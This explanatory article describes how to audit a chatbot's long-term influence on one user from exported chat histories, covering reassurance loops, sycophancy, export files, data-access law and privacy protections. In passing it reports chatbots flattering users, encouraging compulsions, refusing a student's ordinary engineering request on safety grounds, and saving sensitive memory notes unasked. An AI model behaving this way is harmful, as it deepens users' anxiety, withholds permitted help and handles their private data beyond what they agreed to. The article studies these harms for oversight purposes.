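# Auditing an AI assistant's influence from a user's accumulated conversation history

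## What a long chat history can show that a single reply cannot

An audit of an AI assistant's influence examines one person's stored conversations with a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and assesses whether the assistant has changed how that person thinks, decides or acts, and whether the change did harm. Much safety testing looks only at a single reply to a single prompt.

Suppose a man notices a flutter in his chest and asks a chatbot whether it is dangerous. The chatbot explains, accurately and kindly, that such flutters are usually harmless, and lists the signs that mean he should see a doctor. The next day he asks again in slightly different words, and by the end of the month he has asked thirty times and received thirty good answers. A reviewer who saw only one of these answers would rightly approve it, but a reviewer who read all thirty in order, with their dates, would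 start to wonder whether the answers were helping to keep his worry going.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) uses the term "trajectory neglect" for the mistake of concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because nobody found an unacceptable reply in the sample. Its example is a person who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress and offers a plausible reading, but over the weeks the assistant learns which explanations the person responds well to, and the person finds it harder to consider alternatives. The paper presents this as a scenario to investigate and states that it is not evidence that this happens in every system.

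### Messages, turns, conversations and histories

A message is one piece of text from either the user or the assistant. A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply. A conversation is one thread of turns, from the opening of a chat to its last message, and a conversation history is all of one person's conversations with an assistant, with their dates. Not all researchers use these definitions. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), a study of ChatGPT and Gemini logs from 2025, counts every message as a turn and splits long chats into separate "conversations" where the topic changes. The same chat can therefore have twice as many turns in one study as in another.

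Only a history of many conversations can show that a user asked the same question on thirty separate days, or that someone who used to ask for options now asks for verdicts. A single message can show a flattering opening line or a disclosed fear. A turn shows how the assistant responded to what the user said, but checking whether the user took up a suggestion also requires the next turn. A full conversation can show drift, such as the assistant growing more certain about something it first called unclear.

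The timing of messages matters as much as their quantity. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares two users who each signal mental distress ten times. If all ten signals fall in one conversation, the person may just be exploring the subject. If they are spread over ten weekly sessions, they may point to a higher-risk pattern, although the amount of text is about the same.

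Chat histories are also long. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people, covering December 2022 to January 2026. The average participant had 461 conversations over 714 days, totaling about 2,750 turns.

### When influence is harmful

Influence here means a change in what a person believes, decides or does because of the assistant. This includes ordinary help, such as improving a complaint letter, which is no cause for concern. Li and colleagues therefore require the auditor to name an adverse outcome and then examine how it relates to the use of AI. They also distinguish persuasion, which can benefit people by giving them good reasons to change their minds, from manipulation, which exploits a weakness or hides its purpose.

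It is hard to show that an assistant caused a change in its user. If a person grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the isolation may have led the person to turn to the assistant, or both. The user's questions are not an independent measure of the assistant's influence either, because earlier replies may have shaped them.

Three patterns recur in the research on long histories.

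- **Chronic reassurance** is the pattern of the thirty questions: a person asks again and again to hear that a feared thing is not so, feels better briefly, and returns. *Reassurance Robots* (2026), which examines online posts about obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD), includes one from a user whose chatbot eventually refused to go on reassuring them and another from a user whose chatbot encouraged their compulsions.
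- **Steering** is the assistant proposing where the conversation or the person's next action should go, and the person following. One accepted offer is a convenience. Hundreds of them may mean that the assistant is setting the agenda.
- **Handing over judgment** means asking the assistant to supply the verdict, decision or wording on a subjective personal matter. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, contrast "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?" with a request for the different views people might take of the boundary.

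One person can show more than one of these. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a patient, "Hailey", who began using ChatGPT for work emails in summer 2024. Over the next two years, she came to ask it what a boyfriend's messages meant, whether graduate schools would admit her, and whether she and an ex would get back together.

All three may share a cause in sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) links sycophancy to training, because developers tune models on human ratings that reward the answers people prefer. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed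 Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025. In one, a user with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT 5 gave them illness statistics without question and then made things worse with "do you want me to" offers, a complaint that covers both reassurance seeking and steering. Other users, who were dealing with trauma or isolation, wanted affirmation and found it helpful, so the number of agreeable replies does not measure harm.

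Removing the flattery would not remove the patterns either. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed a three-week randomised trial in which 1,015 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot, a contradicting one or a balanced one. Requests for the chatbot's judgment were about as frequent with the contradicting version (5.5%) as with the sycophantic one (5.4%), and less frequent with the balanced one (4.4%). Hailey's case also suggests this. She knew about sycophancy and told ChatGPT to be blunt. When it warned her that the answer would be hard to read, she found it more credible and kept asking.

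### How a machine reads thousands of messages

Reading 2,750 turns per person by hand is tedious, so researchers use a model judge, a language model prompted to apply a codebook to each message. The researchers write the codebook, which defines each behaviour and gives examples of what does and does not count.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use. Its codebook began with 53 behaviours and ended with 28, including a user expressing suicidal thoughts and a chatbot presenting itself as sentient. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it matched each behaviour, using the three previous messages as context. Most behaviours counted as present with a score of at least 7, while the gravest required at least 9.

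To find out whether such a judge can be trusted, people label a sample themselves and compare. The raw percentage of agreement misleads when a behaviour is rare. Imagine two raters who each mark 10 messages in 100 as flattering, entirely at random. They will still agree on about 82 of the 100, mostly because both left the same messages unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

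If the two raters agree on 91 of 100 messages, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Moore and colleagues checked 560 messages and found a kappa of 0.566 between the model's labels and the human labels. Agreement among the humans was 0.613 on a related measure for several raters. So the model did nearly as well as a person on a task where people disagree a good deal.

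One study of 19 people's chat histories found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. All 19 had come forward because something had gone wrong, and without the same count for users who came to no harm, it is hard to say whether 80% is unusual. A judge model given only three earlier messages also can't take last week's conversations into account, so its labels alone don't support a claim about a whole history. Researchers disagree about how much the whole history adds.

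### Who could run an audit

The user is the obvious person to do the audit, because they have access to both the conversations and the life around them. Some users already run small tests. The Reddit users that Noshin and colleagues studied gave ChatGPT deliberately bad business ideas to see if it would object, tried the same prompt on rival chatbots, or pretended to be somebody else. But users may not see the profile the company keeps of them, or the objective for which the assistant adapts to them.

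How much researchers see depends on what volunteers share. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), paid participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan shared their complete ChatGPT histories after a program on their own machines had removed names and email addresses. Cheng and colleagues received only labels, timestamps and summary figures from their 52 donors, not the text. Both samples leave out people who didn't want to share.

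Clinicians usually don't see the chat log. Armstrong relied on observation and on what Hailey reported. Hailey raised the subject, but many patients don't. Of the 42 students in the survey *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* who had used chatbots for their mental health and were or had been in treatment, 35 had not told their therapist or counsellor about it. In *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI*, Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026) provide interview questions about what patients use, why they use it, how attached they are, and how it affects their judgment and daily life. Zaboski and colleagues propose that patients record each use, what triggered it and how they felt afterwards. Neither proposal has been validated yet, but a clinician can learn how the person is doing, which no transcript contains.

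The company has the widest view because it can compare millions of users and knows which model and settings produced each reply. Mitchell and colleagues note that private firms own the vast majority of naturally occurring long-term data. But the company also cannot see what people do after they close the app. A court looks at one case at a time, after the alleged harm, but it can order a company to produce records and compare them with testimony from the family. Moore and colleagues report that two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, with allegations that included dependency, delusions and suicide.

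### Why test users are not enough

Audits of real conversations are needed because, as *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) argues, a company can't find the same harms before release by testing with invented users. Typical audits send prompts to a model with no memory, while real assistants adapt to their users. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) describes how ChatGPT, for example, stores notes about a user for later conversations. An auditor can check a recommendation system's fixed list item by item, but personalisation changes what a language model is likely to write, so the tested assistant differs somewhat from the one the user has. Cha adds that members of one demographic group can experience the same reply differently, and that a single person's view of it can change over time.

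One anecdote shows what a test without the user's chat history could miss. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) recounts an engineering student's report that an assistant refused, on safety grounds, to help choose electrical parts for an aerospace project, then gave detailed help with the same request in a signed-out session. It is unclear whether the stored history caused the refusal. *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment with repeated sessions, provides stronger support for studying people over time. Several effects grew with the number of sessions, similarly in every experimental group, a change that a one-session test could not have detected.

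Simulated conversations can also expose harm that builds up over several turns. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 30 kinds of vulnerable user in 810 conversations with nine chatbots, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. Concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on. The researchers could also rewrite one bad reply and see the following ones improve, which is impossible with an old chat log. But their conversations stopped at ten turns and ran without user memory. Of the things simulated users wanted, reassurance drew the lowest concern scores. A few soothing answers may be harmless, or the harm may appear only after a month of use, which a ten-turn test cannot show.

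Cha's proposal would let users flag "experiential" harms, those they can identify themselves and feel bad about, as they happen. It could miss cases like the man with the flutter in his chest, who might never flag anything because every answer made him feel better. Cha also rejects having the assistant learn each user's limits, since people far from the system's defaults would have to correct it more often and reveal more about themselves. An audit of past conversations spares them the constant correcting but still requires the disclosure.

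### The stages of an audit

For the man in the example, the audit would begin with his data export, the company's file of his conversations and their dates. Before anyone else opens it, someone has to deal with the names, diagnoses and confessions inside. A model judge then labels each message according to whether he is asking for reassurance about his heart. The auditor uses those labels to describe the whole history, for example that he now asks every day, where six months earlier he asked once a fortnight. The auditor then has to decide whether that amounts to chronic reassurance, and how often the same test would wrongly flag someone with a new diagnosis and sensible questions. Finally, the auditor compares the history with his life outside the chat, to see whether his anxiety got worse and whether it would have done so without the chatbot.

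## Getting the record: exports, access rights and data donation

The man who kept asking about his heart can download his conversations himself, whichever of the three big chatbots he used, but what he receives depends a good deal on the company. Companies build these downloads to meet users' requests for their data, not to support research (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026, *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*).

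### Downloading a history from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

To export a ChatGPT history, a user opens Settings, then Data controls, and chooses Export. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, as it stood in December 2026, also describes requesting the data through the company's Privacy Portal. Claude's export button is under Settings and Privacy, on the website or in the desktop app. Users can't export from the phone apps, according to Anthropic's *Export your Claude data*.

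Gemini users can export their chats through Google Takeout, Google's general download service. The chats are under "My Activity", as Google's *Download your Gemini Apps data* explains. The box labelled "Gemini" covers only Gems, the user's customised versions of the assistant. Takeout can also repeat an export on a schedule, which is useful for an audit because each copy preserves chats that the user might delete later.

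| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Up to 7 days | "A small delay" | Hours to days, usually the same day |
| Download link lasts | 24 hours (settings route) | 24 hours, may work only once | 7 days |
| Format | Browser viewer plus JSON, a format programs can read | Not stated in the instructions | HTML or JSON |
| Uploaded files | Included | Left out | Included |
| Model that wrote each reply | Included | Not stated | Absent from published examples |
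| User's ratings of replies | Included | Not stated | Absent from published examples |

ChatGPT exports can take up to seven days, but Epoch AI, a research group whose website computes statistics from people's exports, tells users to expect minutes to hours. It also warns that exports from large accounts arrive as several numbered files, so anyone who analyses only the first will miss part of the history without noticing.

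ChatGPT's file is the best documented. According to Karnam and colleagues, it contains the text of both sides of the conversation, an ID and creation time for each message, the model used, the replies the user rated and the conversations the user shared with others. The model name is especially valuable because, if the assistant started giving more soothing answers in March, the auditor can check whether the model changed then too.

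Gemini's export is an activity log in which each entry holds one prompt and its reply. Portable AI Memory, a project that converts chatbot exports to a common format, explains in *Google / Gemini* how to rebuild the conversations by grouping entries by the conversation ID in their web links, then sorting each group by time. Some exports may lack these links. The sample entry from June 2025 in Krausality's personal blog post *I Tried Exporting My Gemini Chats* has a time, a title and a reply but no link field. With such a file, an auditor could still count the user's questions each day, but would have to guess from the pauses where one conversation ended and the next began.

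Conversations are harder to export from work accounts. ChatGPT Business and Enterprise users have no export button and must ask the workspace owner, which someone who has discussed their marriage on a work account may not want to do. An administrator's export can also include drafts that users don't see by default. Google's *Export Gemini data* notes that the administrators' tool saves all three drafts Gemini writes for each prompt, although users see only one by default. An auditor who counted every draft would triple the number of replies.

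### What the file leaves out

OpenAI warns that an export cannot restore deleted chats, and according to an October 2025 version of Anthropic's instructions, *How can I export my Claude data*, exports excluded deleted messages, files and projects. If a user deletes the chats that embarrass him, the exported history will look calmer than the full one.

Temporary or "incognito" chats are probably missing from exports too. Christakis (2026) compared the policies of five chatbots as of February 2026 in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* and found that these modes generally keep a conversation out of the ordinary history, though the company may still hold it briefly for security. The three companies' export instructions don't mention these modes. People may well use them for exactly the subjects an audit is about.

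Karnam and colleagues' list of the file's contents does not include the system prompt, the company's hidden instructions to the model. If a company rewrote its system prompt to make the assistant warmer, the auditor would see warmer replies under the same model name, and nothing in the file would explain the change.

Companies also hold their own assessments of users. Christakis notes that chats generate safety flags and automated classifier outputs, and found that companies may keep safety scores for seven years. They may also keep chats that a human reviewer has read for up to three years after the user deletes them. So a company may know that its classifier flagged the man's chats, and may still have a copy of a chat that he can no longer retrieve.

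Finally, an export covers only one service. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, studied people who had donated their ChatGPT histories and found that 76.5% used another AI service more than once a month. If the man took his questions to Claude in June, his ChatGPT file would seem to show a recovery.

### Rebuilding what ChatGPT remembered

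An assistant with memory answers partly from stored notes, so an auditor wants to know what those notes contained at the time of each reply. ChatGPT's export allows a partial reconstruction because it keeps the confirmations from "bio", the internal tool ChatGPT calls to save a note. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* searched the exports of 80 donors for these confirmations, then traced each one back to the note and to the user message just before it. It found 2,050 notes from 65 of the donors, across 1,058 conversations.

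Only 84 of the notes, or 4%, followed an explicit request to remember something. The paper concludes that ChatGPT created the other 96% unilaterally. That figure is probably a little high, because the search looked for phrases such as "remember" and "note that" and would miss requests worded differently. It may also have missed requests in other languages, since the paper's example phrases are all English and 48 of the 80 donors lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. But the search would have to have missed a great many requests to change the conclusion that ChatGPT usually saves notes without being asked.

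The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the notes. It labelled 28% of them as containing personal data, as European law defines it, and 7% as containing specially protected data, such as health or sexual orientation. About 35% of participants had health information in their notes, although OpenAI says in its documentation that the system does not store sensitive facts unless the user asks. These percentages are approximate, since GPT-4o's labels matched those of human labellers on 74% of a sample, while the humans agreed with each other on 88%. Most notes (84%) reflected what the user had said.

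Of the notes, 52% described the user's psychology, including one that recorded a fear of failure in major career decisions. Among people with any notes, 46% had at least one that recorded an emotion and 43% had at least one that recorded a belief, according to the workshop version of *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*.

If ChatGPT saved a note that a user worries about his heart, the note could affect an answer about exercise months later, even if he didn't mention his heart when asking. An auditor could go through the notes in date order to estimate which were stored on a given day. The estimate would have errors because users can edit or delete notes, perhaps without leaving a trace in any conversation. Even if a note was stored, that doesn't prove it influenced a particular reply.

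### The legal right to a copy

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to their data even if a company offers no export button. Under Article 15, they can demand a copy of the personal data a company processes about them, and can find out why the company processes it, who receives it and how long the company will keep it. The company has one month to answer. Article 20, on portability, lets people take data to another service in a machine-readable format, but only data they provided.

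Safety scores are inferences about a user, so it matters for an audit whether the right of access covers data a company has derived. *Data Portability Revisited* (2026) states that access covers only input and metadata, not derived data. That is hard to reconcile with Article 15, which it quotes as covering "personal data concerning him or her", whatever the data's source. The restriction to data the person provided is in Article 20. The better reading seems to be that access includes derived data. If so, a European user could ask for safety flags by name in a written request and might receive more than the export contains.

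A legal right of access does not guarantee complete data. Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*, ran automated accounts on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube for a month and compared their own logs of the accounts' activity with the data the platforms returned. TikTok's data matched, while Instagram's and YouTube's had gaps. In real users' files, the viewing history went back to when the account was opened on YouTube, about six months on TikTok and at most two weeks on Instagram. None of the three platforms disclosed in these files why it collected the data, how long it kept the data or who else received it.

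Some omissions become apparent only years later. In *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses*, Pöhn and Gruschka (2025) compared the responses that two long-standing users received in 2018 and 2023 from seven large services, including Google, Amazon and Apple. No service met every requirement. Amazon's 2023 response included 44 new files with data from 2018 or earlier, so the company apparently had information in 2018 that it did not provide.

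Neither audit covered a chatbot, but the test with automated accounts would be easy to adapt to one. A researcher could open an account, hold a few hundred scripted conversations, delete some, make others temporary, rate some replies, and compare the export with the script. Without such a test, an auditor has to trust the companies' descriptions of their export files.

California's Consumer Privacy Act includes a comparable right to know what data a business holds. Researchers at two Californian universities sent requests to OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and other companies, asking, among other things, about the use of their data in training. NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA* describes the replies as thin and reports that none addressed the training question. The researchers and their legal team have asked the state's privacy regulator to confirm that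 the law covers the use of personal data in training. Companies could also fail to address a request for safety flags.

Two newer EU laws could open other routes. The Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers obtain non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines, and the Digital Markets Act requires "gatekeeper" companies to offer users continuous data portability. Both duties apply only to services the EU has designated, such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube under the Digital Services Act. Having many users is therefore not enough to bring a chatbot under either law, and a chatbot that also searches the web does not fit neatly into either Digital Services Act category. Researcher access would also suit questions about whole populations better than an audit of one person, as Zhao and colleagues note of such schemes in general.

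Families of users who have died are in a weaker position than the users were. The GDPR does not cover dead people's data and leaves it to national law. In practice, access depends largely on passwords. OpenAI requires anyone downloading an export from the settings to be signed in to the account, and sends the link to the account's email address or phone number. Relatives who can unlock the user's phone may be able to read everything. Those who can't have to ask the company or go to court, where the company controls the evidence they need to make their case.

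### How people donate a history

Researchers outside the companies mostly rely on data donation. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, describe in detail the procedure used for the four-country panel behind *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*. Between December 2025 and February 2026, they recruited ChatGPT users through Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online jobs. Participants gave their age and gender, consented on the study's website and confirmed that the account was their own. They then requested their export from OpenAI and loaded it into the study's page, where a script running in their own browser removed names before the upload. Participants received a fixed payment of at least the local minimum wage for the time the task was expected to take.

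In this way 1,252 people donated 202,590 conversations, the oldest from December 2022. Their histories vary widely in size, with a median of 60 conversations. A quarter of the donors had 15 or fewer, which is hardly enough to show a pattern. The 300-person European and American dataset avoided such short histories by requiring at least 100 conversations and 90 days of use, but that rule would have excluded more than half of the four-country panel.

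The script cannot remove a description of someone's workplace or divorce, so Roy Chowdhury and Garimella publish labels for each conversation but not the text. Academics must apply to see the text.

Complete histories let researchers compare users with their earlier selves. The share of conversations in which users expressed themselves, for example by disclosing something personal, rose by 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three. It rose for 81% of users, so the overall growth was not simply due to more expressive people joining. However, when a human checked a sample, only 35% of the conversations that the model had labeled expressive actually were, so the true level must be well below the raw count. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also cannot tell whether users had learned to confide in ChatGPT or newer versions of it had led them to share more.

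Researchers can also link a donated history to records from outside the chat. Sehgal and colleagues matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their records on Prolific, a platform where people take part in paid studies. They found that 68.4% had used ChatGPT at least once to help answer a study. In a separate survey of Prolific workers, only 11.3% reported ever using AI this way.

The two groups differ because the survey included people who rarely use ChatGPT, and the donors had each completed about 1,750 studies. But about 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly, so even if every "yes" came from them, the rate among weekly users would be only 18%. Shame does not seem to explain much of the gap, because a question format that hid individual answers raised the estimate only to 14.2%, an increase that could be due to chance. Forgetting may explain more, because the donors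 had used ChatGPT on just 1% of their submissions. People who occasionally ask a chatbot for reassurance may have similar trouble remembering how often they do it.

### Who does not donate

Many people who agree to donate their data never finish the process. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of more than 900 German Facebook users in which about 80% were willing to donate, but only a third of those succeeded, or roughly a quarter of everyone asked. ChatGPT users can wait up to a week for their export, and the download link expires after a day, so a similar dropout rate would not be surprising.

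This would matter less if the people who dropped out resembled those who stayed. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026) allows a comparison, because it surveyed users of Character.AI, a site for chatting with invented characters, and then asked for their chat logs. The 237 people who donated installed a browser extension that exported their conversations, and they could remove sensitive passages before uploading the file.

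The study's supplement is inconsistent about whether donors used chatbots more or less intensely than non-donors. The text says more intensely and cites a table, but the table gives intensity a coefficient of −0.57 (95% confidence interval −0.75 to −0.38), and its caption says intense users were less likely to donate. Each extra point on the intensity scale, which combines daily use with questions such as whether people feel out of touch without their chatbots, was associated with about 43% lower odds of donating. The earlier preprint, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), also reports the negative link, so the sentence in the text is most likely a mistake.

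The people most attached to their chatbots may have been the least willing to donate their logs, although they are the most important to include in an audit of influence. But donors had also used chatbots for longer than non-donors, disclosed more about themselves, had lower well-being and were more likely to be single. A donated sample can therefore contain too few heavy users and too many unhappy people.

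The researchers tried to correct for this with a Heckman model, which estimates each person's probability of donating and uses that estimate to adjust the later results. The donation equation includes length of use, gender, age and relationship status but omits intensity, self-disclosure and well-being. All three predicted donation in the table, so the model may remove only part of the bias.

Sehgal and colleagues offer some reassurance. Of 767 people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories, 425 later donated their Prolific records too, and those who declined used ChatGPT about as much per day as those who agreed. But everyone in that comparison had already agreed to share their chats, so it doesn't cover people who refuse at the start.

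Recruitment skews the samples before anyone is asked to donate. The four-country panel consists of people who do paid online tasks, and about two thirds of them are men, with 77% in India. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, collected a year of ChatGPT histories from 36 American undergraduates without asking their age, gender or field of study, so nobody can check whom the sample represents.

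None of this affects how the man reads his own history unless he wants to know whether thirty questions in a month is unusual. He would then have to compare himself with donors, and if the heaviest users tend not to donate, thirty will look more unusual than it is.

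## Analysing private conversations without exposing them

To find out whether the man is asking about his heart more often, an auditor needs months of his chats. Those chats also show what he does for a living, whom he argues with and what else he is afraid of. Removing his name gives him only limited protection, because a language model can guess a good deal about him from the rest.

### What a history reveals without names

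*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) tested this on the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people from the four-country donor panel. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, filtered out user messages that stated the writer's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. It then read the remaining messages, without ChatGPT's replies, and guessed each person's age bracket, gender and country. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of guesses for a group that were right with the share of the group's members that the model found. A perfect score is 1.

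| Trait | Always guessing the largest group | Conventional classifier | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The model was best at predicting country, although this was partly easy because the Brazilians could be identified by their Portuguese. On age, it barely beat the conventional classifier and correctly classified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. It also misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they had asked about technical subjects.

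These guesses don't name anyone, and millions of people share a country, gender and age bracket. Zaman and Garimella did not try to find out who the donors were. But an employer or ex-partner who already suspects whose file it is could use such guesses to check.

A longer history makes some of these guesses easier. When the model eventually got a person's age right, it typically needed 70% of their messages to settle on the answer, while the first 5% was typically enough for gender and country. Personal details also keep accumulating throughout a history. Before the filtering, 34.5% of the donors' 1.24 million messages contained personal information, and on average 52% of the messages with such information fell in the first half of a history. An auditor who doubles the length of a history to see a trend therefore collects roughly twice as many personal details.

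Users tend to disclose private information late in a conversation. In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues analysed 100,342 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini had shared through public links. In the longer ones, 60% of the private disclosures came in the final quarter. The researchers suggest that people become less careful as they go on. People may also leave specifics, such as an address for a finished letter, until the end. Either way, reading only the ends of conversations, where an auditor would look for drift, wouldn't protect users' privacy.

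An audit of reassurance seeking needs health information more than any other kind. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) used Llama to score 179,057 conversations from the same 1,057 donors, and found personal health information in 21% of them and a high or extreme privacy risk in 3.6%. The 21% is a broad figure because it counts any conversation with at least one message about health, including diet, exercise and sleep. Zaman and Garimella counted individual messages and found that less than 2% were about physical or mental health.

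Zaman and Hoque also examined the notes in ChatGPT's memory. They searched for users' explicit requests to save notes, in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu as well as English, and confirmed the finding of *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* that ChatGPT saves nearly all its notes without being asked. They report that the notes tended to record passing symptoms as lasting diagnoses. In the man's case, a note might record a heart condition when he had mentioned only a flutter. An auditor should protect such notes as carefully as the chats and should not treat them as facts.

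Users regard these conversations as private. Tran, Lu and colleagues, in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Of these, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT. Each person also judged 30 scenarios in which someone shared their conversations, with details such as the recipient and the purpose varied at random. Only consent, anonymity and the removal of personal details changed how acceptable the sharing seemed. Whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company made no detectable difference. But Zaman and Garimella's results show how much personal information can remain after attempts to remove it, so researchers who promise "anonymised" data in a consent form may promise more than they can deliver.

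Storing the conversations also creates a legal risk. Zaman and Garimella mention that logs are among the data now "retained under court order". If a court can make a company keep or produce chats, it may also be able to demand an auditor's copy. A therapist or research group that stores histories can't promise that nobody else will read them, and removing names won't protect a user whose identity the court already knows. The safest course is never to hold the text. An auditor who does hold it can delete it once the labels have passed a check, unless a court order forbids deletion.

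### Keeping the text with the user

The lightest protection is a script that removes names on the user's device before anyone else receives the file. This protects the friends and relatives who appear in the chats, but it doesn't hide a patient from a therapist who knows whose history it is.

Removing names can also remove information the audit needs. If a script replaces every name with the same placeholder, the auditor can't tell whether forty worried questions are about one boyfriend or several. Mollaeefar and colleagues replaced items such as email addresses and phone numbers with codes computed from the originals. Applying the same technique to names would give each person the same code throughout the history, so the auditor could tell which conversations mention the same boyfriend without learning who he is.

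A stronger option is to run the model judge on the user's own computer, so that the text never leaves it. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) object in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* that small on-device models limit the quality of the analysis and that running them can slow the device. They were writing about analysis across a fleet of devices. Speed matters much less to a person auditing a finished history, who can leave a laptop running overnight.

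Getting good judgments from a model small enough to run on a laptop is the harder problem. Zaman and Garimella ran Llama 3.3 70B compressed to four bits per parameter, which still takes about 35 gigabytes, more memory than most laptops have. A model with 4 billion parameters would need only about 2 gigabytes at the same compression. Google uses a model of that size to sort voice recordings by topic, but telling a sensible question about a new symptom from the thirtieth request for comfort is a subtler task. Someone would have to test a small model on that task before trusting its judgments.

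Local analysis doesn't protect the man from people who share his laptop. The export and the results are ordinary files, and a partner who opens them can read everything.

If someone else needs the results, the user can send only labels, dates and counts, as Cheng and colleagues' data donors did. This works well for auditing one person. A list of the dates on which the man asked for reassurance about his heart shows that he went from asking once a fortnight to once a day, without including any of his words. Labels and dates can still reveal enough to harm the user, as in a row that reads "suicidal thoughts, 3 a.m., 14 March".

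The recipient of such a list cannot check the labels. Anthropic had this problem in a 2026 pilot, where three outside research groups studied Claude conversations but received only categories and percentages. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that a badly worded question could put conversations into misleading categories, and that the errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the originals. The groups had tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude conversations.

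One cause of wrong labels was that some questions required an answer every time. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of asking Claude to infer each user's attitude to running. Claude might decide that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is sedentary. The appendix recommends always allowing the answer "nothing notable". When an audit covers only one person, that user can also read their own chats and check a random sample of the labels before sending them.

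### Letting the company's model read: Clio

Anthropic's pilot used Clio, a system in which a model reads the conversations and researchers see only descriptions of large groups. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. Claude summarises each conversation by answering a question, such as what the user wants done, and leaves out private details.
2. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and groups similar answers into clusters.
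3. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A larger Claude model writes a title and short description for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
5. A model reads the descriptions and deletes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the original texts contained information that could identify a person or small group. After the first step this fell to about 1.5%, and the final descriptions contained none. The grader was also a model. It was right on 98% of a test set of 1,237 examples, but it could miss the same things as the models that wrote and screened the descriptions.

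The protections are weaker when Anthropic uses Clio to investigate misuse. Anthropic drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final screening, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* states that Clio never analyses an individual's behaviour, but that can be true only of its use for research.

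Before publishing the pilot's results, Anthropic gave them to a team at Imperial College London, which spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed. However, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that Clio can leak a person's details despite its layered protections, in tests on a local copy with synthetic medical chats.

Clio would be of little use for the man's audit even if it never leaked private information. It would put each of his thirty conversations into a cluster with other people's questions about heart symptoms. A researcher looking at a cluster of 3,000 conversations couldn't tell whether 3,000 people had each asked once or 100 people had each asked thirty times. Each study in the pilot also drew its own random sample of about 250,000 conversations, which would probably have missed most of his.

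Keeping a person's conversations unlinked from each other is part of what protects their privacy. Anthropic argues that combining several studies is not an effective way to identify anyone, because each uses a different sample and period, but says it would revisit this reasoning if it "supported longitudinal research". That condition applies here, because an audit of a user's conversation history is longitudinal research on one person.

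### Adding noise: differential privacy

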